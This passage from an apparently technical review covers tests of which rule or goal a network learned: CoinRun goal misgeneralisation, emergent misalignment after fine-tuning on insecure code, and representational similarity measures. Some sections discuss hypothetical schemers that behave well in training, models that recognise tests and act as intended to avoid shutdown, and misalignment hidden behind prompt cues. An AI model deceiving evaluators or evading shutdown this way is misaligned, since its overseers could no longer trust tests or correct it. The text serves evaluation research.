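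Evidence from another language can also support a hierarchical rule, but its effect is small. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) trained language models on one language and then on English text from which they had removed sentences that reveal the rule for subject-verb agreement. They then tested whether the models preferred a correct English sentence to an incorrect one when another noun came between the subject and the verb.

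Including revealing sentences in the first language raised accuracy by 5.5 percentage points when that language was also English, 1.7 for German, 1.0 for Russian and 0.5 for Japanese. The best accuracy was only 61.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers trained on English twice but gave every word a different code the second time, the benefit disappeared. The models seem to have transferred information about particular words more than an abstract rule.

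### Seventy-nine networks with the same settings

Li and colleagues tested whether their approach to brackets also works for questions, using Qin and colleagues' training procedure. They analysed 79 transformers, each with six layers and about 19 million weights. The networks differed essentially only in their seed, and all reached perfect in-distribution accuracy. For each out-of-distribution sentence, the researchers recorded the probability each network assigned to the main auxiliary as the first word of the question. The networks again formed two groups, one for each rule.

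The researchers looked for attention heads in the first three layers that attend to the main auxiliary just before the network starts the question. A head qualified if it put more than 0.2 of its attention weight on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of in-distribution sentences. Of the 79 networks, 59 had such a head.

Of the 59 networks with such a head, 76% followed the hierarchical rule, and 85% of all the hierarchical networks had one. These figures imply that about 45 of the networks with the head were hierarchical, compared with about 8 of the 20 without it. The head therefore helps predict which rule a network follows, but much less reliably than in the bracket test, especially since about two thirds of all the networks were hierarchical.

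The definition may be part of the reason. The researchers identified the heads on in-distribution sentences, where the main auxiliary is always also the first auxiliary. A head that finds the first auxiliary would therefore meet the definition just as well as one that finds the main auxiliary.

Ablating these heads in the 59 networks that had them raised OOD accuracy by an average of 0.2 percentage points with one method and lowered it by 0.7 points with another. Neither change was statistically significant, and in-distribution accuracy stayed at 100%. The heads help predict which rule a network follows, but this experiment gives no evidence that the network needs them to follow it.

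## Testing which goal an agent or language model has learned

Researchers can use the same method to find out which goal an agent has learned. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives a reward, a number that depends on what happens. Training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. If two goals call for the same actions in every training environment, an agent earns the same reward by pursuing either one. Its actions can show which goal it learned only in a new environment where the two goals call for different actions.

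Here, "goal" describes an agent's behaviour and doesn't imply that the agent wants anything. An agent has the goal of reaching a coin if its actions would get it to the coin across a range of environments.

Let R be the reward the designers intended and R′ another reward that fits the same training. A discriminating environment is one in which the best actions for R and R′ differ. Different rewards are not enough, because they can have the same best actions. If coins are the only source of reward, an agent that earns 10 points per coin should act exactly like one that earns 5.

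### CoinRun

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) presented the first experiments on goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them for an unintended goal. Its best-known experiment used CoinRun, a video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin ends the level and earns a reward of 10, the only reward available.

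In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The agent trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, so it could not succeed by memorising a few routes. In every level, getting the coin and going to the right-hand end required the same actions.

For the test, the researchers moved the coin to a random reachable place. The agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. The researchers report the same behaviour across several seeds.

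They also trained new agents with the coin placed randomly in varying shares of the levels. When the share was just 2%, the agents missed the coin much less often in the test, and larger shares helped more. The original agents therefore failed because their training levels didn't require them to pursue the coin, not because the network couldn't detect coins or the training method couldn't teach it to pursue them.

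"Go to the end" is itself ambiguous, because the agent could be heading for the wall or just moving right. The researchers distinguished between these goals by letting the agent pass through the end wall.

| Level | Goal: coin | Goal: end wall | Goal: move right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end (training) | goes to the end | goes to the end | goes to the end |
| Coin moved | goes to the coin | goes to the end | goes to the end |
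| Coin moved, passable wall | goes to the coin | stays at the wall | goes through the wall |

The agent went through the wall all 114 times it reached it, which supports "move right".

The agent's training method uses two outputs, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to it. Someone who inspected only the critic would have reached a different answer, concluding that the agent's goal was the wall.

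### A maze and a replication

Langosco and colleagues found the same problem in a maze game where a mouse has to reach a piece of cheese. After training with the cheese always in the top right corner, the agent went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. They then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, and enlarged the region in steps. Performance on fully random mazes improved, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. A small amount of variety in training did not help as much in the maze as it had in CoinRun.

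In another version of the maze, the agent was trained to reach a yellow line in a random position. It was then tested with a yellow gem and a red line, so it had to choose between matching colour and matching shape. The agent went for the yellow gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way. Neither choice is wrong, because the training reward did not distinguish between colour and shape.

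In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment with a different learning algorithm and a network with memory, averaging the results over ten seeds. Agents trained with the coin at the end of the level again tended to ignore a coin in the middle. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect it wherever it was.

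### How often an indifferent agent gets the coin

An agent that moves right will sometimes run into the coin by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained a standard agent on levels with the coin at the end, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right got it in 55.50%, so most of the agent's score could come from accidental contact rather than from partly learning the intended goal.

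With so many levels, the sampling error of the difference is only about 0.3 percentage points, so the gap of 3.63 points is not due to chance. The trained agent is better at avoiding monsters and lava, so it gets further and passes more coins, which could explain the gap even if the coin doesn't attract it. Armstrong and colleagues favour this explanation, and they show the agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

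The correction for guessing from an earlier section puts the score in perspective. With a baseline of 55.5%, a score of 59.1% becomes

(0.591 − 0.555) / (1 − 0.555) ≈ 0.08.

Even this 8% may be too high, because the random program is less skilled than the agent. A fair baseline needs an agent with the same skills and no interest in coins. The easiest way to get one is to run the trained agent on the same levels with the coin invisible, and count how often it touches the coin's position. The effect of the coin is then

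P(touches coin | visible) − P(touches the same position | invisible).

Both terms come from the same network, so its skill at avoiding monsters affects both.

Shah and colleagues ran this control and found nearly identical rewards with visible and invisible coins. Langosco and colleagues also estimated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Their agent hit the real coin slightly more often than that, so it may have had a weak tendency to collect coins. Armstrong and colleagues note that their scores differ considerably from the 2022 results because the two papers used different baselines.

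Choosing suitable levels can also reduce the problem. If the coin lies on the way to the right-hand end, both goals lead the agent to it, so the level doesn't show which goal the agent has learned. An agent indifferent to the coin will rarely get it when doing so requires turning back or climbing to a side platform.

Armstrong and colleagues were also promoting a proprietary algorithm, ACE, which got the coin in 71.7% of levels. This score isn't directly comparable with the standard agent's, because ACE received unlabelled images from the test levels and one piece of human feedback, then trained further on levels of the same kind.

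### Failure of ability or of goal

If an agent does badly in a new environment, it may be pursuing a different goal, or it may no longer be able to do anything useful. Shah and colleagues give an example of each from one agent. In training, the agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and it could often follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully despite repeated penalties, which is evidence that it was pursuing a different goal. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is not evidence about its goal.

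Langosco and colleagues turned this distinction into a calculation. Let τ be the agent's path. They compare two probabilities:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) p(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) p(d).

p_agent is an average over possible goals R. It is compared with an average over "devices" d, which are simple fixed rules for choosing an action based on what is immediately ahead. If the reward is low but p_agent is the larger of the two, the path looks purposeful, and the failure counts as goal misgeneralisation.

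They tested this on paths from hand-written policies in a small grid world. A policy that kept going to the goal's old position was about 8 million times more likely to be an agent than a device. A policy that wandered at random until it met a memorised route was about 20 times more likely to be a device. The calculation soon becomes impractical in more complex environments, and it depends on the researcher's list of possible goals.

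Shah and colleagues suggest a more practical criterion, that an agent has the ability to do a task if a little extra training or a better prompt makes it do the task well. In CoinRun, a researcher could briefly train the agent on a few levels with moved coins. If it quickly learns to collect them, lack of ability probably didn't cause its earlier failure. The extra training might also teach the skill, so the researcher should compare it with training from scratch.

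Goals can also be a matter of degree. In another of their experiments, an agent collected apples for reward and shields for protection from monsters. It trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, though less than an agent that always preferred shields would. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes.

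### Language models with the same narrow training

The same ambiguity can arise in a language model without any reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which the model asks for the values of two unknowns and then evaluates an expression. These examples fit two rules, asking for every unknown and asking at least one question before answering. Expressions with one or three unknowns can't separate the two rules. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model asked "What's 6?", which fits only the second rule.

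In more recent experiments, researchers train a model on a narrow behaviour and then test it on unrelated questions. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user, and the model began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. The training examples fit both a narrow behaviour, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "act against the user", so questions about other subjects can show which one the model learned.

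In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and on 12 open models with between 4 and 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code. The secure copy served as a control, because any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. Each copy then completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, and another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10. When given "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", the secure copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship, while the insecure copy described threatening the person with a gun.

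The broad effect appeared in GPT-4o. Of the 12 open models, two showed it on both seeds tested and three showed it on only one. The table gives the difference in average score between the secure and insecure copies of those five models. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Model | Parameters | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06* | 4.42* |
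| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00* |

Larger models tended to show larger effects, with a correlation of 0.67, mostly because of the models above 200 billion parameters. Llama's effect with its first seed was not significant, but at 0.99 it was almost as large as Qwen3-235B's significant effect of 1.02. Llama's result therefore does not show that this copy of the model generalised narrowly. Two seeds are also far too few to estimate how often a given model generalises broadly.

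The choice of questions also affects the result. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the original study's eight main questions, which Betley and colleagues picked afterwards for their interesting answers, gave a misalignment rate of 20%, compared with 6% for the 48 questions fixed in advance.

### Is the narrow solution equally good?

Schreiber and Goldstein also tested checkpoints from each run. At step 8 of 40, one DeepSeek-V3.1 run had gained 93% of its final skill at writing insecure code, but its answers to the other questions were not significantly worse than the secure copy's. Over the remaining steps, the skill barely changed while the gap in scores grew to 3.06 points. Across the seven runs with a broad effect, the last checkpoint without a significant gap had an average of 93% of the final skill. That checkpoint had 97% in one Qwen3-235B run and 75% in the other.

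These results suggest that a model can have nearly all of the narrow skill but show little of the broad effect. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a gap that isn't statistically significant may still be real.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared training loss instead of skill and got a less hopeful result. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, varying how the learning rate rose and fell during training. They looked for pairs of runs where one had both a lower loss and better-aligned answers. The largest difference they found in such a pair was small, and it shrank as they used more questions. In most of their other experiments, misalignment also increased as the loss fell.

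The two findings are compatible because two checkpoints can have the same score for writing insecure code but different losses. The score can level off while the loss, which depends on the probability of every word, continues to fall. Zhang and colleagues varied only the learning-rate schedule on one model and one dataset, so their results don't show whether another change would produce a narrow solution with an equally low loss.

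What the training examples imply also matters. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control from the original study in which the broad misalignment largely disappeared when the same vulnerable code was presented as material for a security course. The paper also reports that removing a small set of directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and that adding those directions to a model without the fine-tuning raised it to as much as 45.4%. Because these experiments changed the activity directly, they are stronger evidence that it causes the behaviour than a correlation between the two would be.

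Models with the same overall rate of misalignment may have generalised differently. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Twelve of the datasets had a control with the same prompts and harmless answers. Models with nearly equal overall rates could have very different profiles, so a single score could hide the difference between a model that deceives and one that gives dangerous advice. But they used only one seed for each combination of model and dataset, so some of the differences may be due to chance variation between training runs.

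### Several motivations that fit the same training

The behavioural selection model is an informal argument about what we can infer from reinforcement learning about a model's motivations. It assumes that training strengthens whatever internal patterns lead to rewarded behaviour, so training favours any motivation that leads to high reward.

Take a coding agent whose reward depends on passing automatic tests and on a score from another network. Three kinds of motivation could all earn the highest reward:

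- The agent seeks reward itself, or something closely tied to it, such as keeping its influence after training.
- It has some long-term aim and behaves well in training because that is how it gets to act on the aim later. The argument calls such an agent a schemer.
- It has a bundle of narrower drives, such as passing tests and pleasing the scoring network, which together cover every training situation.

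The motivation the developers intended may earn less reward than these. If some of the automatic tests are wrong, an agent that tries to write correct code will fail them.

Developers could try to tell the motivations apart by credibly offering the agent a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. An agent that seeks reward for its own sake should accept. One that seeks lasting influence should refuse, because accepting would give the developers a reason to retrain it. A schemer should refuse for the same reason, and an agent with the intended motivation should refuse for a different one. The offer therefore tests for reward-seeking but does not distinguish among the other motivations.

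One objection is that equal reward doesn't make motivations equally likely. Training never covers every possible behaviour, and habits from earlier training on human text persist. Supporters of the argument accept this and treat reward as one influence alongside others, such as how simple a motivation is to represent. The order of training may also matter, because an agent penalised early for one way of cheating may never try a subtler version that would have earned reward. Developers also test models before release and retrain those that behave badly, which selects against open reward-seeking but may favour motivations that look good in tests.

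Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) raise a deeper objection in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, concluding that there is no objective measure of whether a system is directed at a goal. They point out that we can always describe a goal in more detail. A tennis player may aim to win, or to win within a certain time, and most matches won't show which. They also warn against confusing having a goal with being able to reach it. If a maze contains no cheese, a mouse that wants cheese can do no better than one that wanders at random.

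An extrapolation test can survive this objection if its claim is modest. The passable wall showed that "move right" predicts the CoinRun agent's behaviour better than "go to the wall". It didn't settle whether a more detailed description would do better still. The behavioural selection model is more exposed, because its definition of motivation is loose enough to describe any behaviour at all, if we allow a separate motivation for every situation. It makes a testable prediction only after someone names a few motivations and works out what each would do. (The next section considers whether behaviour can identify an internal algorithm at all.)

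### A grid world with changed maps and probes

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested the language model GPT-OSS-20B by changing its environment and examining its internals. The model had to move through a grid to a goal square, with the whole map in its prompt. The grids ranged in size from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15, and in layout from no walls to a full maze.

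They first changed the maps in ways that kept the difficulty the same, by reflecting, rotating or transposing the grid, or by swapping the start and the goal. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on performance, so the agent was not relying on a habit such as heading for one corner.

They then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, the agent still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. Langosco and colleagues had seen a stronger version of this behavior in 2022, when an agent trained with few keys and many chests went out of its way to collect every key after keys became plentiful. The language model's training had presumably included many games in which keys are worth having.

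In grids with two equally short routes, one of them with a useless key, the agent picked up the key 67.3% of the time. As in CoinRun, this figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, because an agent indifferent to keys might take that route half the time, or more often if it prefers, say, to start by moving right. The researchers ran matching grids without the key, but their comparison doesn't include how often the agent took the same route.

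Arghal and colleagues tested whether bad moves came from a different goal or from a mistaken view of the map. They trained a probe, a small network that reads the model's internal activity, to predict what was in each square, and it was about 70% accurate. They then worked out the best moves on the predicted map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were bad on the real map were good on the predicted one. A researcher who looked only at behaviour might have counted those moves as evidence against the goal.

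The figure may overstate how many errors come from a mistaken map. In a full maze, each square has only one best move. If the predicted map pointed to one of the three other moves for reasons unrelated to the agent's choice, it would match the agent's wrong move about a third of the time. The measured share in full mazes was 37.4%. The agent's moves also fit the real map better than the predicted one (about 87% against 82.5%), so many errors in the predicted map must come from the probe. When the researchers altered the model's activity one layer at a time at the positions the probe used, the agent's moves didn't change. The probe shows that information about the map is present at those positions, but not that the agent uses it.

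### What counts as outside

The CoinRun researchers knew where the coin was in every training level, but language models are first trained on an enormous amount of text that developers often don't disclose. Even when researchers know that a question is outside the fine-tuning data, they can't rule out that the model has seen something like it before.

It can be just as unclear what the training rewarded. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early model that gave detailed advice on shoplifting even though OpenAI had trained it to be helpful, truthful and harmless. It might have learned to be informative even when that was harmful. But the people who rated its answers were told to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded such answers, in which case the model learned what it was trained to do.

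Researchers have defined "outside" in two ways for fine-tuned models. Domingues and colleagues sort every test question into one of 15 subjects and drop those that match the training subject. For example, they leave out requests for malware when testing a model trained on insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) uses a continuous measure, the distance between a prompt and the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal activity. Misalignment was lower for more distant prompts in all twelve settings tested.

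The second result is a reason to report how far each question is from the training data instead of treating all unrelated questions alike. It may also help explain why, in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, training on reckless medical advice made all 12 models worse on the same 240 sentences, while training on insecure code did so in only 28% of runs. Many of the sentences concern harm and safety, which are much closer to medical advice than to code.

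Fine-tuning on only one narrow behaviour is also unusual. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites an argument by Minder and colleagues that it is an unrealistic stand-in for full training, and that researchers should mix in ordinary data. Rates of broad misalignment measured without that data are poor estimates of the rates in a commercial model.

### When a model recognises the test

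All these tests assume that the model behaves the same way in a test as it would elsewhere. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that violates this assumption. It pursues an unwanted goal, but it can work out that its developers will shut it down if it misbehaves, so it acts exactly as intended throughout training. If it also recognises the extrapolation test, it will act as intended there too, and the test can't distinguish it from a model that learned the intended goal.

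More trials help only if the model sometimes fails to recognise them as trials. Suppose it recognises 99% of them and misbehaves only on the rest. There is still a 37% chance that 100 independent trials all look fine. Questions from one benchmark tend to share a style, so they are far from independent.

Tests can also miss misalignment in a simpler case, where the model is not being deceptive. Domingues and colleagues cite work in which attempts to remove emergent misalignment only hid it. The models passed the standard tests but misbehaved when the prompt contained certain cues. Adding such a cue to the standard questions turns them into discriminating inputs for these models.

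Researchers can check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test by giving it the same task with and without signs that it is being tested. They can also draw test inputs from real use, which leaves the model less to recognise. If the signs alone change its behaviour, ordinary test scores aren't a reliable guide to its goal. Even if its behaviour stays the same, the model may be relying on a sign that the researchers failed to remove.

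## What a result does and does not show about the internal algorithm

Extrapolation tests record a network's outputs, but researchers usually want to know how the network produced them. The outputs alone support some conclusions about this, while others require more behavioural tests or evidence from inside the network.

### What follows from the outputs alone

If two networks give different outputs for the same input, they compute different functions. One such input is enough to prove this, unless the outputs are partly random.

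The difference doesn't reveal which algorithm either network uses. Suppose two networks have learned to double whole numbers from 0 to 10. Given 20, one outputs 40 and the other outputs 20. The network that outputs 20 could be following either of these procedures:

- Look up x in a table of doubles. If x is above 10, use the entry for 10.
- Compute 2x. If the result is above 20, output 20.

One procedure uses memory and the other uses multiplication, but they give the same output for every whole number from 0 upwards, so no such input can tell them apart.

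The algorithm that explains the OOD answers may also not be the one the network uses in-distribution. The network that outputs 40 could be doing this:

- If x is 10 or less, look it up in a table.
- If x is above 10, compute 2x.

It would pass every extrapolation test of doubling, yet it answers all the training examples from memory. Training is unlikely to produce exactly this network, because no training example would teach it the second line. But a milder mismatch does occur, since the bracket networks that followed FIRST-SYMBOL on the OOD strings can't have relied on that rule alone in-distribution.

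Identical outputs don't prove identical algorithms either. These two procedures agree on every number:

- Double x, then add 2.
- Add 1 to x, then double the result.

In practice a researcher tests only some inputs, so two networks that agree on all of them may still disagree on others.

Two networks that compute different functions may still use the same method. For example, two networks might each keep a running total, with one losing 0.1% of it at each step and the other losing 1%. After five steps they retain 99.5% and 95.1%, so both can pass a lenient training threshold. After 100 steps they retain 90% and 37%. Whether they count as using one algorithm or two depends on how detailed the researcher's description is.

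### Testing the nearest variants

Even if a network's answers match only one of the rules a researcher listed, an unlisted rule may predict the same answers. A researcher can't test every possible rule because there are infinitely many. It is more practical to take the matching rule, weaken one part of it, and look for an input on which the weaker version gives a different answer.

If a network answers false to a set of strings that have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, as the NESTED rule predicts, it might be tracking the nesting, or it might be checking only the counts and one or two positions.

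| String | NESTED | Counts equal and first bracket opens | Counts equal, first bracket opens and last closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| `)(` | false | false | false |
| `())(` | false | true | false |
| `())(()` | false | true | true |

Strings like ")(" can't separate any of these rules. Only the last string separates NESTED from both of its weaker versions. A network could also check the running total at only a few fixed positions, so the test strings should have errors at many different positions.

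Some alternative explanations are not rules of this kind. Far from the training range, for example, the activation function alone may determine the shape of the model's answers.

### When a network fails the test

A network that gives the wrong answers outside its training range may still have learned the right rule. Psychologists have tested this possibility in people. Said and Fischer (2021), in *Extrapolation accuracy underestimates rule learning*, argued that people must know the rule to extrapolate accurately, but may know it and still fail to apply it.

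In their first experiment, 511 people learned how the number of bacteria in three cultures fell over time. Each culture followed the formula

y = 1500 − e^(a(x + 50) + 2),

with a slightly different value of a. Participants guessed the number at eight times from 5 to 40 and saw the correct answer after each guess. They then typed predictions for five times from 45 to 65 without feedback.

For the first culture, where a = 0.045, the correct number at time 65 is about 194. A straight line through the last two training points gives 649, and repeating the last training value gives 1,076. Said and Fischer classified people as rule-based if their errors were clearly smaller than those of the straight line, and as exemplar-based if their errors fell between those of the straight line and those of the repeated value.

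Participants also chose which of six graphs best described the culture. Two were straight lines, two were curves of the correct shape and two were bell curves. Of the people classified as exemplar-based on the first culture, 67% chose a curve of the correct shape, and 37% chose the one that also had the correct steepness.

Guessing would give 33% and 17%. Applying the earlier correction for guessing changes the two figures to about 50% and 24%. Choosing a graph is also an imperfect measure of knowing the rule. The graphs covered the training times, so some people may have picked one by checking it against values they remembered. Across all three cultures, only slightly more of the people who extrapolated well chose the correct shape (65%) than of the exemplar-based group (61%).

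The second experiment dealt with some of these problems. It had 660 participants and used two of the cultures. Some people typed their predictions as before, while others drew the curve by clicking points on a grid. Said and Fischer scored the drawings in two ways, by the size of the errors and by whether the curve had the right shape. The table gives the share of people classified as rule-based.

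| Response | Scoring method | First culture | Second culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed numbers | Size of errors | 19% | 17% |
| Drawn on a grid | Size of errors | 45% | 16% |
| Drawn on a grid | Shape of curve | 50% | 57% |

For the first culture, drawing made a large difference even with the same scoring method. For the second, which had the gentler curve, drawing made no difference, and the whole increase came from scoring the shape. The shape scores also depend on how strict the scoring rule is. When Said and Fischer required the curve to get steeper at every point, the shares fell to 20% and 29%.

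A third group typed their answers with all the earlier values still on the screen and did no better than those who saw one value at a time. Forgetting the earlier values therefore doesn't explain the poor extrapolation.

A neural network might similarly fail because its output layer can't produce numbers larger than those in training, even if it keeps a correct running total. Researchers can check for this by scoring the pattern of its answers as well as their accuracy. They can also freeze the rest of the network, retrain the output layer on a few out-of-distribution inputs, and test it on others. If the network then succeeds, the total was probably already available. Researchers should give a randomly initialised network the same retraining, to check that retraining alone doesn't teach the task. Success would still only show that a new output layer can use the total, which the original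 network may not have done.

### Learning speed as further evidence

The two procedures for 2x + 2 are an example of a general problem. Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters argue in *Using transfer learning to identify a neural system's algorithm* (2025) that almost any mapping from inputs to outputs is compatible with many algorithms, some of them fundamentally different. Testing new inputs or measuring reaction times rules out some of these algorithms, but many remain. If researchers attribute an algorithm to a system from its outputs alone, the algorithm is only a short description of those outputs.

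The usual alternative is to search a network for parts that match the steps of an algorithm, but researchers often can't find them. Morrison and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly the network learns related tasks, because it should learn a new task faster if its current algorithm needs fewer changes.

| New task | Starting from "double x, then add 2" | Starting from "add 1 to x, then double" |
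|---|---|---|
| 4x + 2 | change the multiplier | change both numbers |
| 4x + 4 | change both numbers | change the multiplier |

The experiment started with 100 small ReLU networks trained to compute 2x + 2 for inputs from −50 to 50. Copies of each network were then trained on six pairs of new tasks like the pair in the table, with multipliers from 4 to 20. A network counted as using an algorithm if its copies learned the task favoured by that algorithm faster in at least five of the six pairs. By this standard, 13 networks used "double, then add 2", 54 used "add 1, then double", and 33 fitted neither.

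If each pair were a coin toss, only about 22 of the 100 networks would have qualified, so the preferences are real. But the six pairs are very similar, so a network that favours one kind of task for any reason will tend to favour it in all of them. The consistency shows that the networks differ in how they learn, but not that they use different algorithms.

Extrapolation could not have separated the two groups, and performance on inputs from 50 to 150 and from 500 to 600 was indeed not significantly related to the classification. The similarity of the networks' internal activity didn't separate them either. Linear formulas could recover both x + 1 and 2x from every hidden layer of the networks, because each is a linear function of the input, so finding one of these values inside a network is not evidence that the network uses it.

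The researchers found similar groups in two image tasks, where a network could detect two shapes jointly or separately. They trained 60 networks on each task. The method classified 29 networks as detecting the shapes jointly and 24 as detecting them separately on flat images, compared with 20 and 36 on images of three-dimensional scenes.

A very small hand-built network exposes a problem with the method. The network multiplies x by a weight of 2 and adds a constant set by another weight of 2, so anyone inspecting it would say that it doubles x and then adds 2. Consistent with that reading, it learned 4x + 2 faster than 4x + 4 when trained with ordinary gradient descent. Adding a penalty for any gap between the two weights reversed the result, even though the network started with the same weights both times.

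Morrison and colleagues leave open whether this is an error in the method or a sign that a network's algorithm depends partly on how it learns. Someone who takes "algorithm" to mean the steps that produce the current output will see it as an error. Learning speed can still be evidence when outputs fit both accounts, provided the researcher states which learning procedure produced the result.

### Comparing internal activity

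A more direct check on a behavioural verdict is to see whether networks that extrapolate alike are also alike inside. Researchers run two networks on the same inputs and compare the activity of a chosen layer. A common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which in its linear form is

CKA(A, B) = ‖ABᵀ‖² / (‖AAᵀ‖ ‖BBᵀ‖).

A and B are tables of the two networks' activity, with one row per neuron and one column per input, after subtracting averages. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is 1 if one network's activity is a rotated or rescaled version of the other's, and 0 if the two are unrelated.

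Similar activity doesn't guarantee similar outputs. For example, two networks can each have one hidden neuron with activity x, but one outputs x and the other outputs −x. A network can also contain an extra neuron that the output ignores, which changes the activity but not the function. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2026) uses exact mathematics to show that two-layer linear networks can compute the same function with different internal activity, or different functions with the same activity. In these networks, resistance to noise in the weights forced the activity to reflect the task, but low error on new data and resistance to noisy inputs did not.

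*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proves that similar representations do guarantee similar function, under a strict definition of similarity that requires preserving all the information about the input. This guarantee covers what a suitable output layer could extract from the activity. It doesn't cover what each network's own output layer does with that activity, so the two results are compatible.

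Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), checked how well such measures track OOD behaviour in trained networks. In each collection of networks, they took the one with the highest OOD accuracy as a reference. Using activity recorded only on ordinary inputs, they then tested whether networks less similar to the reference also had lower OOD accuracy.

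The table gives the rank correlations, averaged over layers. A value of 1 means the two orderings match perfectly. Procrustes distance measures how far apart two sets of activity remain after the best rotation, and PWCCA is based on correlations between weighted combinations of neurons.

| Networks | OOD test | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 copies of BERT from one pretrained model | Sentences where the word-overlap rule fails | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
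| 100 smaller BERT models from ten pretrained models | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| The same 100 smaller models | Numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| 100 image classifiers | 19 kinds of image damage | 0.06 | 0.04 | not possible |

McCoy and colleagues trained the 100 copies in the top row. Internal activity on ordinary sentences was a fair guide to how those copies would extrapolate, but the image classifiers' internal activity was almost no guide to theirs. Ding and colleagues suggest that out-of-distribution accuracy varied too little in the harder cases, or that other differences from pretraining hid the relevant ones. Either way, a researcher can't assume that a measure that works on one population of models will work on another.

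CKA can also miss large changes. In the last layer of one BERT model, the researchers had to delete 97% of the principal components, the main directions in which activity varies, before CKA showed a bigger difference than it shows between two seeds. By then, a simple classifier's accuracy on that layer had fallen from 80% to 63%, and guessing would give 50%.

Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, located the difference between McCoy and colleagues' copies more precisely. They took the ten copies that did best on the word-overlap test and the ten that did worst, and joined the early layers of one copy to the later layers of another. When both copies came from the same group, the combined network lost almost no accuracy on ordinary sentences. When they came from different groups, joining them in the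 last quarter of the layers reduced accuracy significantly. CKA also separated the groups, but only in the later layers.

All the copies therefore seem to build similar features early on and differ in how they use them near the end. But Brown and colleagues grouped the copies by OOD score and did not try to find the groups from internal data alone. Their result confirms a behavioural division and shows where it arises, but we can't tell from it whether the same comparison would have revealed the division without those scores.

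In other findings, more similar activity went with less similar behaviour. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) reports that models had more similar activity on ImageNet photographs they labelled differently than on those they labelled the same. As an earlier section describes, stronger feature learning made recurrent networks more alike internally but less alike in their OOD behaviour.

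Measuring a property of each network's activity may sometimes be more useful than comparing two networks. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026), failures on new kinds of data were associated with overcompressed object manifolds, in which the activity for images of one category filled too small a region. The paper also describes conflicting earlier results about geometry and out-of-distribution performance.

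### Connections in weight space

Researchers can also compare the weights themselves. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, did this with the same 100 copies of BERT. They mixed the weights of two copies,

θ(α) = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B,

and measured the loss on ordinary held-out sentences as α went from 0 to 1. If the loss rises above a straight line drawn between its values at the two ends, a barrier separates the copies. Its height is the largest gap between the loss and that line.

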